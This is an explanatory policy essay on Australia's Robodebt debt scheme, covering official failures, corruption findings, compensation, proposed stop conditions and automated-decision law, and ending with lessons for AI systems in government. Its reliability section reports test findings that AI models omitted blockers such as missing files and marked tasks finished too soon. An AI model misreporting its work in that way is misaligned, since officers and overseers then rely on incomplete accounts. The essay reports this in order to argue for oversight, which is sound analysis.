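Tudge's public language about welfare fraud made it easier to dismiss people who raised concerns. A brief copied to his office in December 2016 put fraud at 0.1 per cent of the social security debt raised in 2015–16. The Commission inferred that he knew its contents, but he did not publicly correct the confusion between fraud and accidental overpayment.

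### DHS's response and the PwC report

Senior DHS staff also treated the criticism mainly as a media problem. On 2 January Golightly asked for options for a media strategy. The department's spokesman then repeated a set of standard lines that nobody had critically evaluated. The Commission found that after one recipient died, Campbell and Golightly were chiefly concerned with distancing the death from the online system.

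On 31 January 2017 Campbell contacted Terry Weber, a partner at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The firm worked for DHS on the Scheme's operational problems from February to early June. Its staff understood that they were to deliver a report. They had nearly finished one that described deficiencies in the Scheme, but DHS never received the final version.

The Commission concluded that Campbell had decided DHS should not receive PwC's report, because its contents would damage the department's reputation and her own. The Commission inferred this from the contract, the almost finished report and the decision not to complete it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated the PwC engagement and cleared Campbell of corrupt conduct. That does not make the decision sensible, because DHS had paid for an outside examination of a failing programme and ended up without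 the written conclusions.

Campbell also disputed the criticism that she had ignored Peter Hanks's lecture on the Scheme's illegality that July. Her solicitors submitted that she had not actively chosen to do nothing, because the responsible lawyers had never proposed any action. The Commission rejected this and criticised her apparent lack of interest in Hanks's arguments. The lawyers did not recommend a response and the secretary did not ask for one, which shows how a warning can go unanswered without anyone deciding to reject it.

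### Savings that never arrived

The government was also losing its financial reason to continue. DHS had overestimated the number of debts and their average size, and had to hire staff it had planned to do without. Services Australia's figures show that DHS raised debts in about 55 per cent of cases where it asked people to explain a discrepancy, well below the 80 per cent it had publicised in early 2017. The Scheme ultimately saved less than a tenth of the amount budgeted.

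As returns fell, the government looked for stronger ways to collect debts rather than asking whether the programme was worth continuing. It had already obtained a law allowing orders that stopped some people with debts from leaving the country. In June 2018 Michael Keenan, Tudge's successor, approved the use of these orders for Robodebt with the comment "We can go harder with this measure".

Keenan knew that averaging could produce inaccurate debts, but DHS had told him the legal basis was sound. The Commission thought he should still have satisfied himself that his department was acting lawfully.

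### Stuart Robert and the end of averaging

Stuart Robert was the minister when the legal position collapsed. The Department of Human Services already had the Australian Government Solicitor's advice from the Masterton case. Renee Leon, the department's secretary, wanted Robert to be told about the advice orally so that fewer people would see it. Tim Ffrench, a departmental lawyer, said he took a copy to a meeting on 4 July and explained the problem, but he made no record.

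Robert told the Commission that it would be extraordinary for officials to leave such important advice out of a written brief. The Commission agreed the omission was remarkable but found that he had learned of the advice and its effect at the meeting.

Twenty-seven days later he claimed in an interview that 99.2 per cent of the debts were correct. He said the department had reviewed the cases in which people could not explain their income and confirmed the debts, but it had not done so. In September he gave a different basis for the figure, saying that people had overturned only 0.8 per cent of the debts on appeal.

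The Commission could reproduce a figure that low only by counting debts changed after a tribunal review. Department staff had revised about another 16 per cent of debts after internal reassessment or review. Even with those included, the figure would not measure accuracy, because many people with false debts never challenged them.

Robert said he had a "strong personal view" that averaging produced wrong debts, but had to defend the programme because of Cabinet solidarity, the convention that ministers publicly support Cabinet's decisions. The Commission replied that the convention does not require a minister to make factual claims he knows are false.

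The Solicitor-General's advice then took five weeks to reach him:

| Date in 2019 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 March | AGS recommends getting senior counsel's advice, possibly from the Solicitor-General. Preparing and delivering the request takes five months. |
| 24 September | The department receives the Solicitor-General's opinion, and Leon gets a copy the same day. |
| 29 October | Robert learns of the opinion. |
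| 7 November | DSS and Campbell, by then its secretary, learn of it. |
| 8 November | Robert and Leon meet to discuss what to do. |
| 12 November | Ministers discuss the opinion before a meeting of Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee. |
| 19 November | Robert announces that the government will stop raising debts solely from averages. |

Robert and Leon gave conflicting accounts of the 8 November meeting. Robert's diary note recorded a formal instruction to stop using the tax data to raise debts. Leon said she recommended an apology and he answered, "We absolutely will not be doing that, we will double down". The Commission thought he probably did say "double down", but meant the government would look for other ways to recover debts, not that he rejected the Solicitor-General's opinion. It found that he had not given the instruction he claimed and that Leon took the first steps to end averaging.

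Leon had also delayed, although as secretary she was responsible for getting the Solicitor-General's opinion urgently and passing it on. The Commission did not think she acted in bad faith, and suggested she may have hesitated partly because both departments discouraged bad news. But throughout those eight weeks the government had its most senior legal adviser's opinion that the method was unlawful, and nobody had been required to stop using it as soon as the opinion was given.

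### Sanctions for public servants

In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the public service, published its findings on the officials referred to it. It found that 12 current and former public servants, including Campbell and Leon, had breached their duties a total of 97 times.

Leon accounted for 13 of the breaches. They concerned her assurance to the Ombudsman that the legal position was "not uncertain", her failure to correct it, the delay in asking the Solicitor-General for an opinion, and her slowness to pass on that opinion and stop averaging. She replied that she had acted with integrity and in line with public service standards.

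By then neither she nor Campbell was running a department. The Royal Commission had foreseen this problem in Recommendation 23.7, which asked Parliament to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and to allow formal disciplinary declarations against people who had left. Such a declaration records misconduct, but it cannot demote someone who has already left the job.

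### How the corruption investigation came about

The Royal Commission referred six people to the NACC in July 2023: Morrison, Campbell, Annette Musolino, Catherine Halbert, Serena Wilson and Mark Withnell. The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying the Royal Commission had already fully explored the issues.

Hundreds of people complained. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC's Inspector, who handles complaints about the agency, then examined the decision. She found it flawed because the head of the NACC had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge appointed in December 2024 to reconsider the referrals, decided that all six raised corruption issues and that an investigation was in the public interest. The investigation began on 4 April 2025 under a deputy commissioner,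 Kylie Kilgour.

NACC (2026) announced the result on 11 March 2026: serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, and no corrupt conduct by the other four.

The NACC did not refer either case to prosecutors because key admissions and statements were inadmissible in criminal proceedings. As Monash Lens explains, anti-corruption bodies can override the right not to incriminate oneself, but the law then prevents prosecutors from using the compelled answers against the person who gave them. The compelled testimony still helped give the public a fuller account of what Withnell and Wilson had done.

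### The sealed chapter

Holmes recommended keeping the chapter containing the referrals sealed so that it would not prejudice later court cases. Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, promised in *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter* to publish it at the first appropriate opportunity. When the NACC finished its investigation, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek announced in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that the government would table the chapter.

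The chapter became public the next day. It also recommended investigations by the federal police, the Public Service Commission, a legal professional body and heads of departments. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), Attorney-General Michelle Rowland told Parliament all the investigations were complete.

Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told the news agency AAP that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In 2017 Centrelink had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a repayment plan. Afterwards she could not afford medical care for her daughter.

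### Compensation

The first class action settled in November 2020, after the government had begun refunding debts. The refunds returned people's own money but did not compensate them for lost savings, missed medical treatment or years of distress.

The Royal Commission later wrote that elements of misfeasance in public office appeared to exist. An official commits this civil wrong by misusing public power, knowing that the act is unlawful or being reckless about whether it is. A further class action settlement provides $475 million for about 125,000 people, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. That averages $3,800 each. The people who represented the group in court are to receive between $20,000 and $25,000.

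In September 2026 the government said it would introduce a law exempting the compensation payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without an exemption, Centrelink could count the compensation as income and cut the benefits of people it had wrongly billed. The government expected to pay the money by the end of the year.

Adding the $475 million to the Royal Commission's estimate of the Scheme's net cost brings the total to about $1.04 billion. Taxpayers pay this, so compensation puts financial pressure on a future government but very little on the officials who might repeat the mistake.

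### Whether sanctions years later improve oversight

Holmes made the referrals to hold individuals to account and to reinforce the importance of integrity in the public service. There is a good case for them, because Withnell's assurance to DSS removed an objection that might have prevented the Scheme, and Wilson's answers weakened the best chance of ending it early. Officials tempted to do the same now know that an investigator may later read their emails.

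But the finding against Withnell came 11 years after his conduct, and the one against Wilson nine years after hers. Officials under pressure from a minister are unlikely to give much weight to a finding that might come a decade later. Monash Lens argues that many senior public servants already fear for their jobs because they work on fixed-term contracts, while ministers can escape blame by saying nobody advised them.

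Some failures are also easier to sanction than others. An investigator can check a false statement against the documents, but it is harder to prove that someone deliberately avoided asking a question, so officials may even benefit from not knowing. If they expect written warnings to become evidence against them, they may prefer unrecorded briefings like the one Robert received in July 2019. Recommendation 23.8, which calls for standards on documenting important decisions and discussions, would help only if people also have a duty to act on what they record.

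Leon's case makes it harder to argue that punishment will encourage officials to speak up. She took the first steps to end averaging but still received 13 breach findings. The findings were for delay and for misleading the Ombudsman, not for stopping the Scheme, but a nervous official may notice only that the secretary who finally acted was found in breach. Campbell, who ran DHS when the warnings were strongest, also received findings, so it would be wrong to conclude that doing nothing was safe.

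Sanctions for deception are worth keeping, but they cannot replace a rule that stops the system. Chaney (2026), in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, welcomed the corruption findings and called for stronger regulation of automated decisions. The NACC made no recommendations because it considered earlier changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman sufficient to prevent the same kind of corruption. Those changes do not specify when a running system must stop.

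### Stop conditions set before launch

A stop condition is a result that requires an agency to pause a system. Cabinet should approve the stop conditions when it approves the programme, and give a particular office-holder the power to enforce each one. A minister in Tudge's position could then no longer say that stopping the system would overturn Cabinet's decision.

The table proposes five for a debt programme like Robodebt. The numerical limits are examples, and an agency would need to set its own based on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

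| Condition | Who can halt the system | What stops | When Robodebt would have met it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a pilot, non-response is more than 10 percentage points above the costing assumption | Secretary of the Department of Finance | Expansion beyond the pilot | June 2015 |
| More than 10 people in a random monthly sample of 200 debts turn out to owe nothing | The agency's head of internal audit | All new debts from that method | Probably in 2015 |
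| The tribunal rejects the method and the agency does not appeal in time | Secretary of DSS | The method, in every case | Soon after the March 2017 ruling |
| Family or staff connect a death or serious self-harm with the programme | Head of the agency's social work service | New letters and debt collection, until an outside review of the whole process | By July 2017 |
| A lawyer outside the programme advises, even in draft, that the method is unlawful | Chief counsel of DSS | New debts and collection | August 2018 at the latest |

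The date for the second condition is an estimate because DHS never took such a sample. But the limit of 10 in 200 is only 5 per cent, and about a quarter of DHS's older, more selective investigations had found no debt. The sample must include debts that nobody has disputed, or the agency will repeat Robert's mistake.

None of these people should have a savings target for the programme. Even so, an official may hesitate to halt something a minister is defending on television. The agency can make halting it easier by requiring each of them to certify every month that their condition has not been met. If a certificate is missing, the system should automatically stop sending letters, so an official with doubts would only have to decline to sign.

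A minister should be able to restart the system, because elected governments are responsible for their programmes and some alarms will be false. But the minister should have to sign and publish the reasons, and should not be able to restart a method that the government's lawyers consider unlawful. The signed reasons would make it clear who had chosen to continue. If Robert had needed to answer advice in writing, he would also have found it difficult to say he had never properly received it.

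Restarting a paused system should depend on evidence about the original problem. DHS paused part of the online system in early 2017, but used the time to improve the user experience rather than to settle whether averaging was lawful.

The government would have lost little money by pausing Robodebt in 2017, though such losses are the usual objection to a pause. Parliament had removed the six-year time limit for recovering social security debts just before the criticism peaked, so the government could have stopped for months and still collected every genuine debt later. Recommendation 18.2 would bring the limit back. If Parliament does so, it could suspend the limit during a safety pause, so that an agency never has to choose between checking its debts and losing the right to collect them.

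## Putting safeguards into law

An agency could adopt stop conditions, sample audits and clearer debt notices without new legislation, but a later minister could drop them just as easily. The Royal Commission made two cautiously worded recommendations for putting safeguards for automated decisions into law. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to "consider legislative reform" to bring all automation in government services under one consistent framework. It also said that people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and agencies should open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

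Recommendation 17.2 lists technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability as matters the auditor should examine, but it does not list lawfulness. Robodebt would probably have failed on fairness, but an auditor who kept to the list could have left open whether the scheme was lawful, as the Ombudsman did in 2017.

The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023, but committed mainly to considering them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet said the government would consider a legal framework and an auditing body, and would ensure "appropriate oversight" in the meantime. The government did not promise to publish business rules.

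### What has happened since 2023

The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, speaking with 46 stakeholders and receiving more than 40 submissions, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) told a Senate committee that the department was still developing the framework, which would be technology-neutral and so cover fixed rules as well as AI.

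In July 2026 ministers announced the same work again as one of five priorities in the Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended the work three years earlier.

| What the Commission recommended | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A consistent legal framework | The Attorney-General's Department is still developing one |
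| A clear path to review | Depends on the law governing each programme |
| Plain-language explanations on websites | A narrower duty to disclose automation in privacy policies starts on 10 December |
| Business rules open to experts | No general requirement |
| A body to monitor and audit automation | None set up for this purpose, though the Ombudsman can investigate |

Meanwhile, federal policy on AI in government has concentrated on increasing its use. The government's November 2025 plan for AI in the public service expands GovAI, a secure hosting service where agencies can build their own tools, and adds a chat tool for public servants. The government has also given the new Australian AI Safety Institute $29.8 million over four years to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators, but the institute has no regulatory powers.

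In November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, as reported in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. If the regulator covers only AI, it will not oversee systems like Robodebt or the aged care assessment tool, which apply fixed rules.

### The disclosure duty in the Privacy Act

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* sets out when the duty applies:

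- A computer program makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making one.
- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
- The program uses that person's personal information.

The policy must describe the kinds of decisions made and information used. The duty also covers older systems that make decisions after the start date.

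Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that "computer program" has a broad meaning, which can include ordinary word-processing tools as well as chatbots. Other terms are less settled. In May 2026, less than seven months before the duty began, the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), published an issues paper asking organisations how they understood phrases such as "making a decision", according to techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*.

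This duty would have done little for someone with a Robodebt. DHS would have had to say in its privacy policy that it used tax data in automated decisions about debts, but it would not have had to tell Deanna Amato that it had done so in her case, or show her the income it had assumed for each fortnight. In 2023 the government said people would also get a right to request meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but by March 2026 it was only "considering" that proposal.

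Agencies have also neglected an existing duty to disclose. Freedom of information law requires them to publish information about how they operate, and the regulator, the OAIC, considers this to include their use of automated decisions. In October 2025 it checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, according to its *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies*. Only four disclosed that they did so. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and none of the 23 published a policy on their use.

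Some of the 19 agencies that said nothing about automation may not have used their authority to automate decisions, but an outsider could not tell which ones had. The new duty could leave the same uncertainty unless the regulator checks agencies' privacy policies against the systems they run.

### What the NDIS law lets computers decide

While the general framework was still in development, Parliament authorised more automation in disability services. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that a bill to amend the scheme passed the Senate on 18 August 2026 and the House of Representatives the next day, and became law on 20 August.

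The bill allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reported that the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. In law, a state of mind can mean being satisfied, for example, that a person meets the conditions for support. These decisions are much harder to reduce to a formula than the calculation of a welfare payment.

The University of Technology Sydney (2026) criticised the bill in June for allowing computers to decide both who could enter the NDIS and what support they needed. The bill would require the government to issue guidance on automated decisions, but did not specify what the guidance must contain. It also removed automated decisions from the usual internal review by a more senior officer. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said it would be harder to get an automated NDIS decision reviewed.

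Those criticisms concern the bill before the government amended it in July and August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) states that the July amendments were meant to strengthen safeguards for participants and make the law clearer. The government argues that the law as a whole protects the NDIS for future generations. Weisenberger, a strong critic, wrote after the vote that the law still gave decision-making powers to a computer program and removed the right of appeal. In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney told Parliament that the government was introducing automated tools to determine eligibility and then the level of support.

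An automated decision must still be lawful and rational, so a participant could in principle argue, as Amato did, that the evidence could not support the conclusion. But Amato's case depended on arithmetic that anyone could check. Errors in an automated assessment of how much help someone needs to live at home are harder to prove, which makes review by an experienced person more important.

### The Chaney bill

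On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, which proposes the framework the Royal Commission had asked the government to consider. It would regulate automation that other laws authorise, without giving agencies any new power to automate. The table lists the bill's main provisions and how each might have affected Robodebt. Its account of the provisions is based on the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

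| Subject | What the bill would require | Likely effect on Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Safeguards for significant automated administrative action by federal bodies | Covers the online system, but perhaps not the manual version |
| Limits | No unlawful automation and, with exceptions, no automation of discretionary judgements | Small, because the debts were already unlawful, DHS went ahead despite DSS's warnings, and averaging involved no discretionary judgement |
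| Before launch | A risk assessment | Depends on who does it and whether anyone else sees it |
| Notice | Notice and a meaningful explanation for the person affected | Large, if the explanation shows the assumed fortnightly income |
| Human oversight | The ability to override high-risk automation | Large for individual debts, if staff may act on evidence that contradicts the average |
| Review | Existing ways to challenge a decision remain | Small, because few people appealed |
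| Audit | A public register of systems, and review and audit by the Ombudsman | Large, if the Ombudsman recalculates debts and examines their legality |

Kate Chaney MP also promises a "fast, genuine right to review" in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). She argues that one standard for all agencies would end the practice of fixing broken systems one at a time. Her example is aged care, where she says the government has now agreed to an override, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect". Under that test, an assessor might be unable to act when a funding level is probably too low but not obviously wrong.

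Chaney accepts the case for automation. In a speech quoted in *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026), she said automation could process routine cases faster and more consistently, leaving staff to handle those that need judgement and empathy. Advocates for older people and people with disability supported her call for safeguards.

OPAX lists no stage for the bill after 7 September, when it was introduced and its second reading began. An independent introduced the bill, so it is unlikely to become law without government support, and the government is working on its own framework.

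Andrew Wilkie, another independent, had introduced a narrower bill in 2025. It required human oversight before a debt above $2,000 or a payment cancellation took effect, according to The Australia Institute (2025). Amato's original debt of $2,754 would have qualified. But Carney's figures of $1.751 billion across 794,000 debts give an average of only about $2,200, so a large share were probably below the threshold. A limit on the size of each debt also doesn't account for how many people receive one, and 500,000 false bills for $1,500 do more damage than a handful for $5,000.

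### Whose decision it is

If a computer raises a debt and no official considers it, the law must still specify who made the decision. Otherwise, an agency might argue that nobody had made one, so there was nothing to appeal. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which helps agencies prepare legislation, a system needs express authority from Parliament to make an administrative decision. The law should also specify the position of the person ultimately responsible, usually a minister or agency head, and treat the computer's decisions as that person's.

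Making a named official responsible for automated decisions makes it clear whom to challenge. It would also have helped Robodebt recipients when DHS refused or delayed the formal decision they needed to reach the tribunal. But a department secretary cannot examine 20,000 decisions a week, so the official may be responsible in name only. One person can examine the method used to make those decisions, so Parliament could require the named official to certify it before launch and again at fixed intervals, with the legal advice and error rates attached.

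Earlier guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) recommends that agencies consider keeping computers out of certain functions, such as reviewing other decisions. It also recommends an express duty to notify each person affected. According to the guidance, parliamentary committees generally expect an Act to identify which decisions an agency may automate. These are sensible defaults for people who write bills, but they do not bind Parliament. The 2026 note tells agencies to seek advice before automating discretion or evaluative judgement. The NDIS bill expressly allowed both to be automated.

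### Whether to ban fully automated adverse decisions

Parliament could require a person to make any decision to refuse a benefit or raise a debt. Supporters of such limits told the Senate inquiry into AI that some government decisions should be left to humans alone. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties wanted a human in the loop for every public sector use of AI, and a right to speak to a person about the decision. Another witness, Anton van den Hengel, argued that people are inherently biased too, and that a machine's bias is easier to measure and correct. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* includes both sets of evidence.

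Until 5 February 2026, British data protection law generally prohibited decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they were made solely by computer. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may now make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Burges Salmon's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* notes that people must be able to obtain human intervention, and that good reviewers would need to understand a system's limitations. The European Union has kept its default ban, according to Hogan Lovells.

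The British approach lets an agency automate simple cases and concentrate its staff on disputed ones. Its weakness is that people usually have to ask for human intervention. Few people with a Robodebt appealed, so a right to ask for it would probably have helped few of those who owed nothing.

A ban on fully automated decisions would have stopped the online version of Robodebt, but DHS could have gone back to the manual version and had staff approve the same averages. The law would therefore need to specify what the person involved must do. A better rule for debts might let a computer close a case or increase a payment on its own, but require an official to examine evidence for the relevant fortnights before the agency demands money. The burden of a slow process would then fall on the agency rather than on the people it wrongly bills. The agency would also have a reason to collect fortnightly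 records automatically, which would make the checks quicker.

### Publishing code or rules

In Recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission asked agencies to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. For a system like Robodebt, the rules matter more than the code. Anyone who has worked irregular hours can see the flaw in a sentence explaining that the system divides an employer's reported income total evenly across fortnights, but they might miss it in thousands of lines of code.

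Code is still useful to an auditor, because a program may not follow its published rules. A description of averaging, for example, would not have revealed the errors that counted the same employer twice. An agency could publish the rules and worked examples, and give the code to the auditor and experts who ask to test it.

Companies that sell systems to government may object to disclosing how they work. Simon Bush of the Australian Information Industry Association told the Senate inquiry that developers who had spent tens of billions of dollars on large language models should not have to give everyone their algorithms. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties accepted that private firms have an interest in secrecy but wanted government agencies to meet a higher standard. An agency can settle this by buying only systems that an outside auditor may inspect. Agencies have a stronger reason to keep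 some fraud-detection rules confidential, since people could use them to avoid detection. That reason does not apply to the formula for calculating a debt, because the legislation that sets entitlements is already public.

People affected by a decision also need an explanation of it, even if the algorithm is published. In February 2025 the EU's highest court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to a concise explanation they can understand, and that a complex description of an algorithm is not enough by itself. The Law Council of Australia made a similar point to the Senate inquiry and also asked for disclosure of the data and operating rules.

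### Carney's case for systemic safeguards

Terry Carney argues in his 2026 article that the reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct wrong decisions, but neglect measures to prevent or respond to harm across a whole system. He wants broader measures, including new regulatory bodies and oversight that begins before people complain.

Part of Carney's evidence comes from abroad. Countries rely in different proportions on preventive rules, tribunals and courts to hold officials to account, and he writes that all three have failed in comparable welfare cases. He cites research that blames secrecy, complex rules, a lack of legal aid and strong political pressure to impose conditions on welfare. Appeal rights and disclosure duties cannot remove that pressure.

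He also argues that risk-based frameworks misjudge welfare. This is a difficulty for the Chaney bill, which has stronger controls for high-risk systems. In *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, Chaney (2026) presents risk-based requirements as a way to keep the burden on agencies low. That makes sense for a system that books appointments, but an agency that rates its own systems can avoid the stronger controls by underestimating the risk. DHS told staff in 2017 that it had not changed how it calculated debts, and a department prepared to say that would probably have rated Robodebt as routine. Parliament could reduce the problem by classing every system that raises debts or cuts payments as high-risk.

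There is a reasonable case against more preventive rules. The Amato lawsuit, over one person's debt, helped end averaging for everyone. The government has since changed how agencies prepare budget proposals and answer the Ombudsman, which could prevent errors as well as correct them. More rules would also cost money and delay useful automation. Robodebt was already unlawful, so another Act requiring agencies to obey the law might add little.

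The automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments, which the tribunal failed to detect, support Carney's view. In August 2025 the independent MP Helen Haines told Parliament that the Ombudsman had found 964 people whose payments were unlawfully cancelled between April 2022 and July 2024. The cancellations continued for a year after the Royal Commission reported. The Ombudsman's investigation may have helped those people, but only after they had lost income.

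The government wrote in 2023 that the Commission's recommendations were not enough to prevent another Robodebt. It agreed with Catherine Holmes that much would depend on the will of the government of the day. But it declined to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents, saying ministers and officials need to be able to speak frankly. The public may therefore be unable to compare an agency's rules with what Cabinet approved, even if the agency publishes them.

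Parliament should establish the auditor first because Robodebt went ahead even though it was already unlawful. A framework without an auditor would rely on the same departments to judge their own compliance. An auditor could do useful work before Parliament agrees on the rest of the framework, provided the law guarantees its funding and requires it to recalculate samples of decisions and report on whether they were lawful. It should also be able to suspend a system that fails, a power that neither Recommendation 17.2 nor OPAX's summary of the Chaney bill mentions.

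## Applying the lessons to more capable AI systems

An auditor could have rejected Robodebt after reading a one-sentence description of its rule, which spread the total pay an employer reported evenly across fortnights. Anyone who knew the rule could work out who would get a false bill, and that answer held until someone rewrote the rule. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, learns from examples how to interpret documents. It has no such rule for an auditor to read, and nobody can list in advance the cases it will get wrong.

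Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a problem for the rule of law. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same inputs, but a learned system may not, so two people with identical records could get different decisions. Andrews concludes that government systems whose decisions affect a person should run on rules, or at least have their outputs tested against rules. The objection still applies, although models have improved greatly since then. An agency can reduce the variation by fixing the model's version and settings, but the next update may change the results again.

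| | Income averaging | A model that reads payslips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of errors | One rule that conflicts with the Act | Misread documents, guesses, misunderstood instructions |
| Who gets a wrong result | People with uneven earnings | Possibly a scattering of people, or a group nobody thought to test |
| Effect of a change | Staff can read the new rule | An update may fix some errors and add others |
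| Explanation | The formula | Fluent text that may not describe how the model reached its answer |
| Useful test | Work through a few invented people by hand | Compare many outputs with the original records |

A model can repeat Robodebt's error as well as make errors of its own. If an agency instructs it to fill gaps in income records by averaging, it may do so in every case, so someone still has to check that the instructions are lawful.

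Fluent explanations create a new difficulty. DHS sent debt notices without reasons, whereas a model could write a persuasive page of reasons for each recipient. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that an explanation is little use to someone contesting a decision unless they also get the evidence. Someone told only that their risk score was 0.73 cannot check it or show that it should have been lower.

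Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, people with at least some access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart coded the cases alone and says the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court or regulator, so the figures don't show that access to evidence makes people win. Deanna Amato's case still illustrates the argument, because it depended on the government's lack of evidence about her fortnightly income, and a better-written letter would not have supplied that evidence.

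Other parts of oversight change much less. A debt needs legal authority whatever calculates it, and Cabinet needs an accurate description of the method. Recipients need an appeal, and someone must be able to stop the system. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. They also argue that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk of deploying it. They use this to support their proposal for a register of agents, but the point holds without one. If officials know a model can make errors they cannot predict, they have a reason to limit what it does.

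### What a model might have changed in 2015

DHS averaged income partly because it lacked the staff to collect fortnightly figures. A capable model weakens that excuse because it could read the payslips and prepare the figures. A proper investigation might then take an officer closer to half an hour than three hours, which would cut the staff needed by up to five-sixths. Someone would still have to demand the payslips from employers first.

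A model could also have flagged people whose earnings were irregular. An ordinary program could have done this for many of them in 2015, because DHS already held the income they had declared each fortnight.

Reading the tribunal's rulings is a better example of work that people could not keep up with. A model could have read all 13,000 decisions a year and grouped DHS's losses by reason, so that hundreds of rulings against averaging appeared as one problem.

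A current model given the Social Security Act and a plain description of averaging would probably have noticed the legal conflict. But DSS noticed it in 2014 and the Scheme still went ahead, and a model that saw only the Cabinet proposal would have found no mention of averaging. If officials had asked a model for the best legal defence of a programme already running, it might have produced a better-cited version of DSS's 2017 advice.

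So a model would have helped most where staff lacked time, and least where they knew about the problem and did nothing. An agency should have someone outside the programme give the model the actual design documents and ask whether the programme is legal. The answer should go to both the chief counsel and the programme's manager, in a record the manager cannot delete.

Recipients can use AI as well. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, told a conference in September 2026 that people's own AI agents might one day find and use government services for them. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that he saw proof of identity and liability for mistakes as obstacles. Someone with a debt notice could already give a chatbot the notice and their payslips and ask whether the figures agree. This could make appeals much less daunting if the notice shows the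 calculation, but it would not help people who never receive the notice.

### Recent evidence on reliability

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the two new models did about as well as an earlier one on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. However, in a result directly relevant to paperwork, they more often failed in two tests to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (see "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

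In a welfare case, the missing file could be a payslip. An officer who reads a complete-looking summary has no reason to look for a document the model never found. Two tests by one developer show that a new model can improve overall while getting worse at something an agency depends on, but they cannot show how often a model would miss documents in real debt cases. An agency would have to measure that itself. It should also count the missing records with an ordinary program instead of relying on the model to report them.

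Early users complained that the same models sometimes marked tasks as finished too soon or got stuck in unproductive loops, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. The complaints are anecdotal, but OpenAI's reply is a good reason for anyone buying a model to test the exact version that will handle the cases.

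Human checking has limits too. In one trial, trained doctors became less accurate after receiving faulty AI advice. AI systems are also becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### What Australian agencies use now

Services Australia has reason to automate because its workload is so large. Its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) reports about 10 million customer interactions in a typical week and 468.5 million claims in 2023–24. The agency wants to automate predictable, repetitive work so that staff can spend more time on people with complex needs.

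Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, dated October 2025, says the agency does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions where AI assists. The agency promises to pause any system immediately if it stops meeting governance requirements. By May 2026, Services Australia had made only minor changes to the statement.

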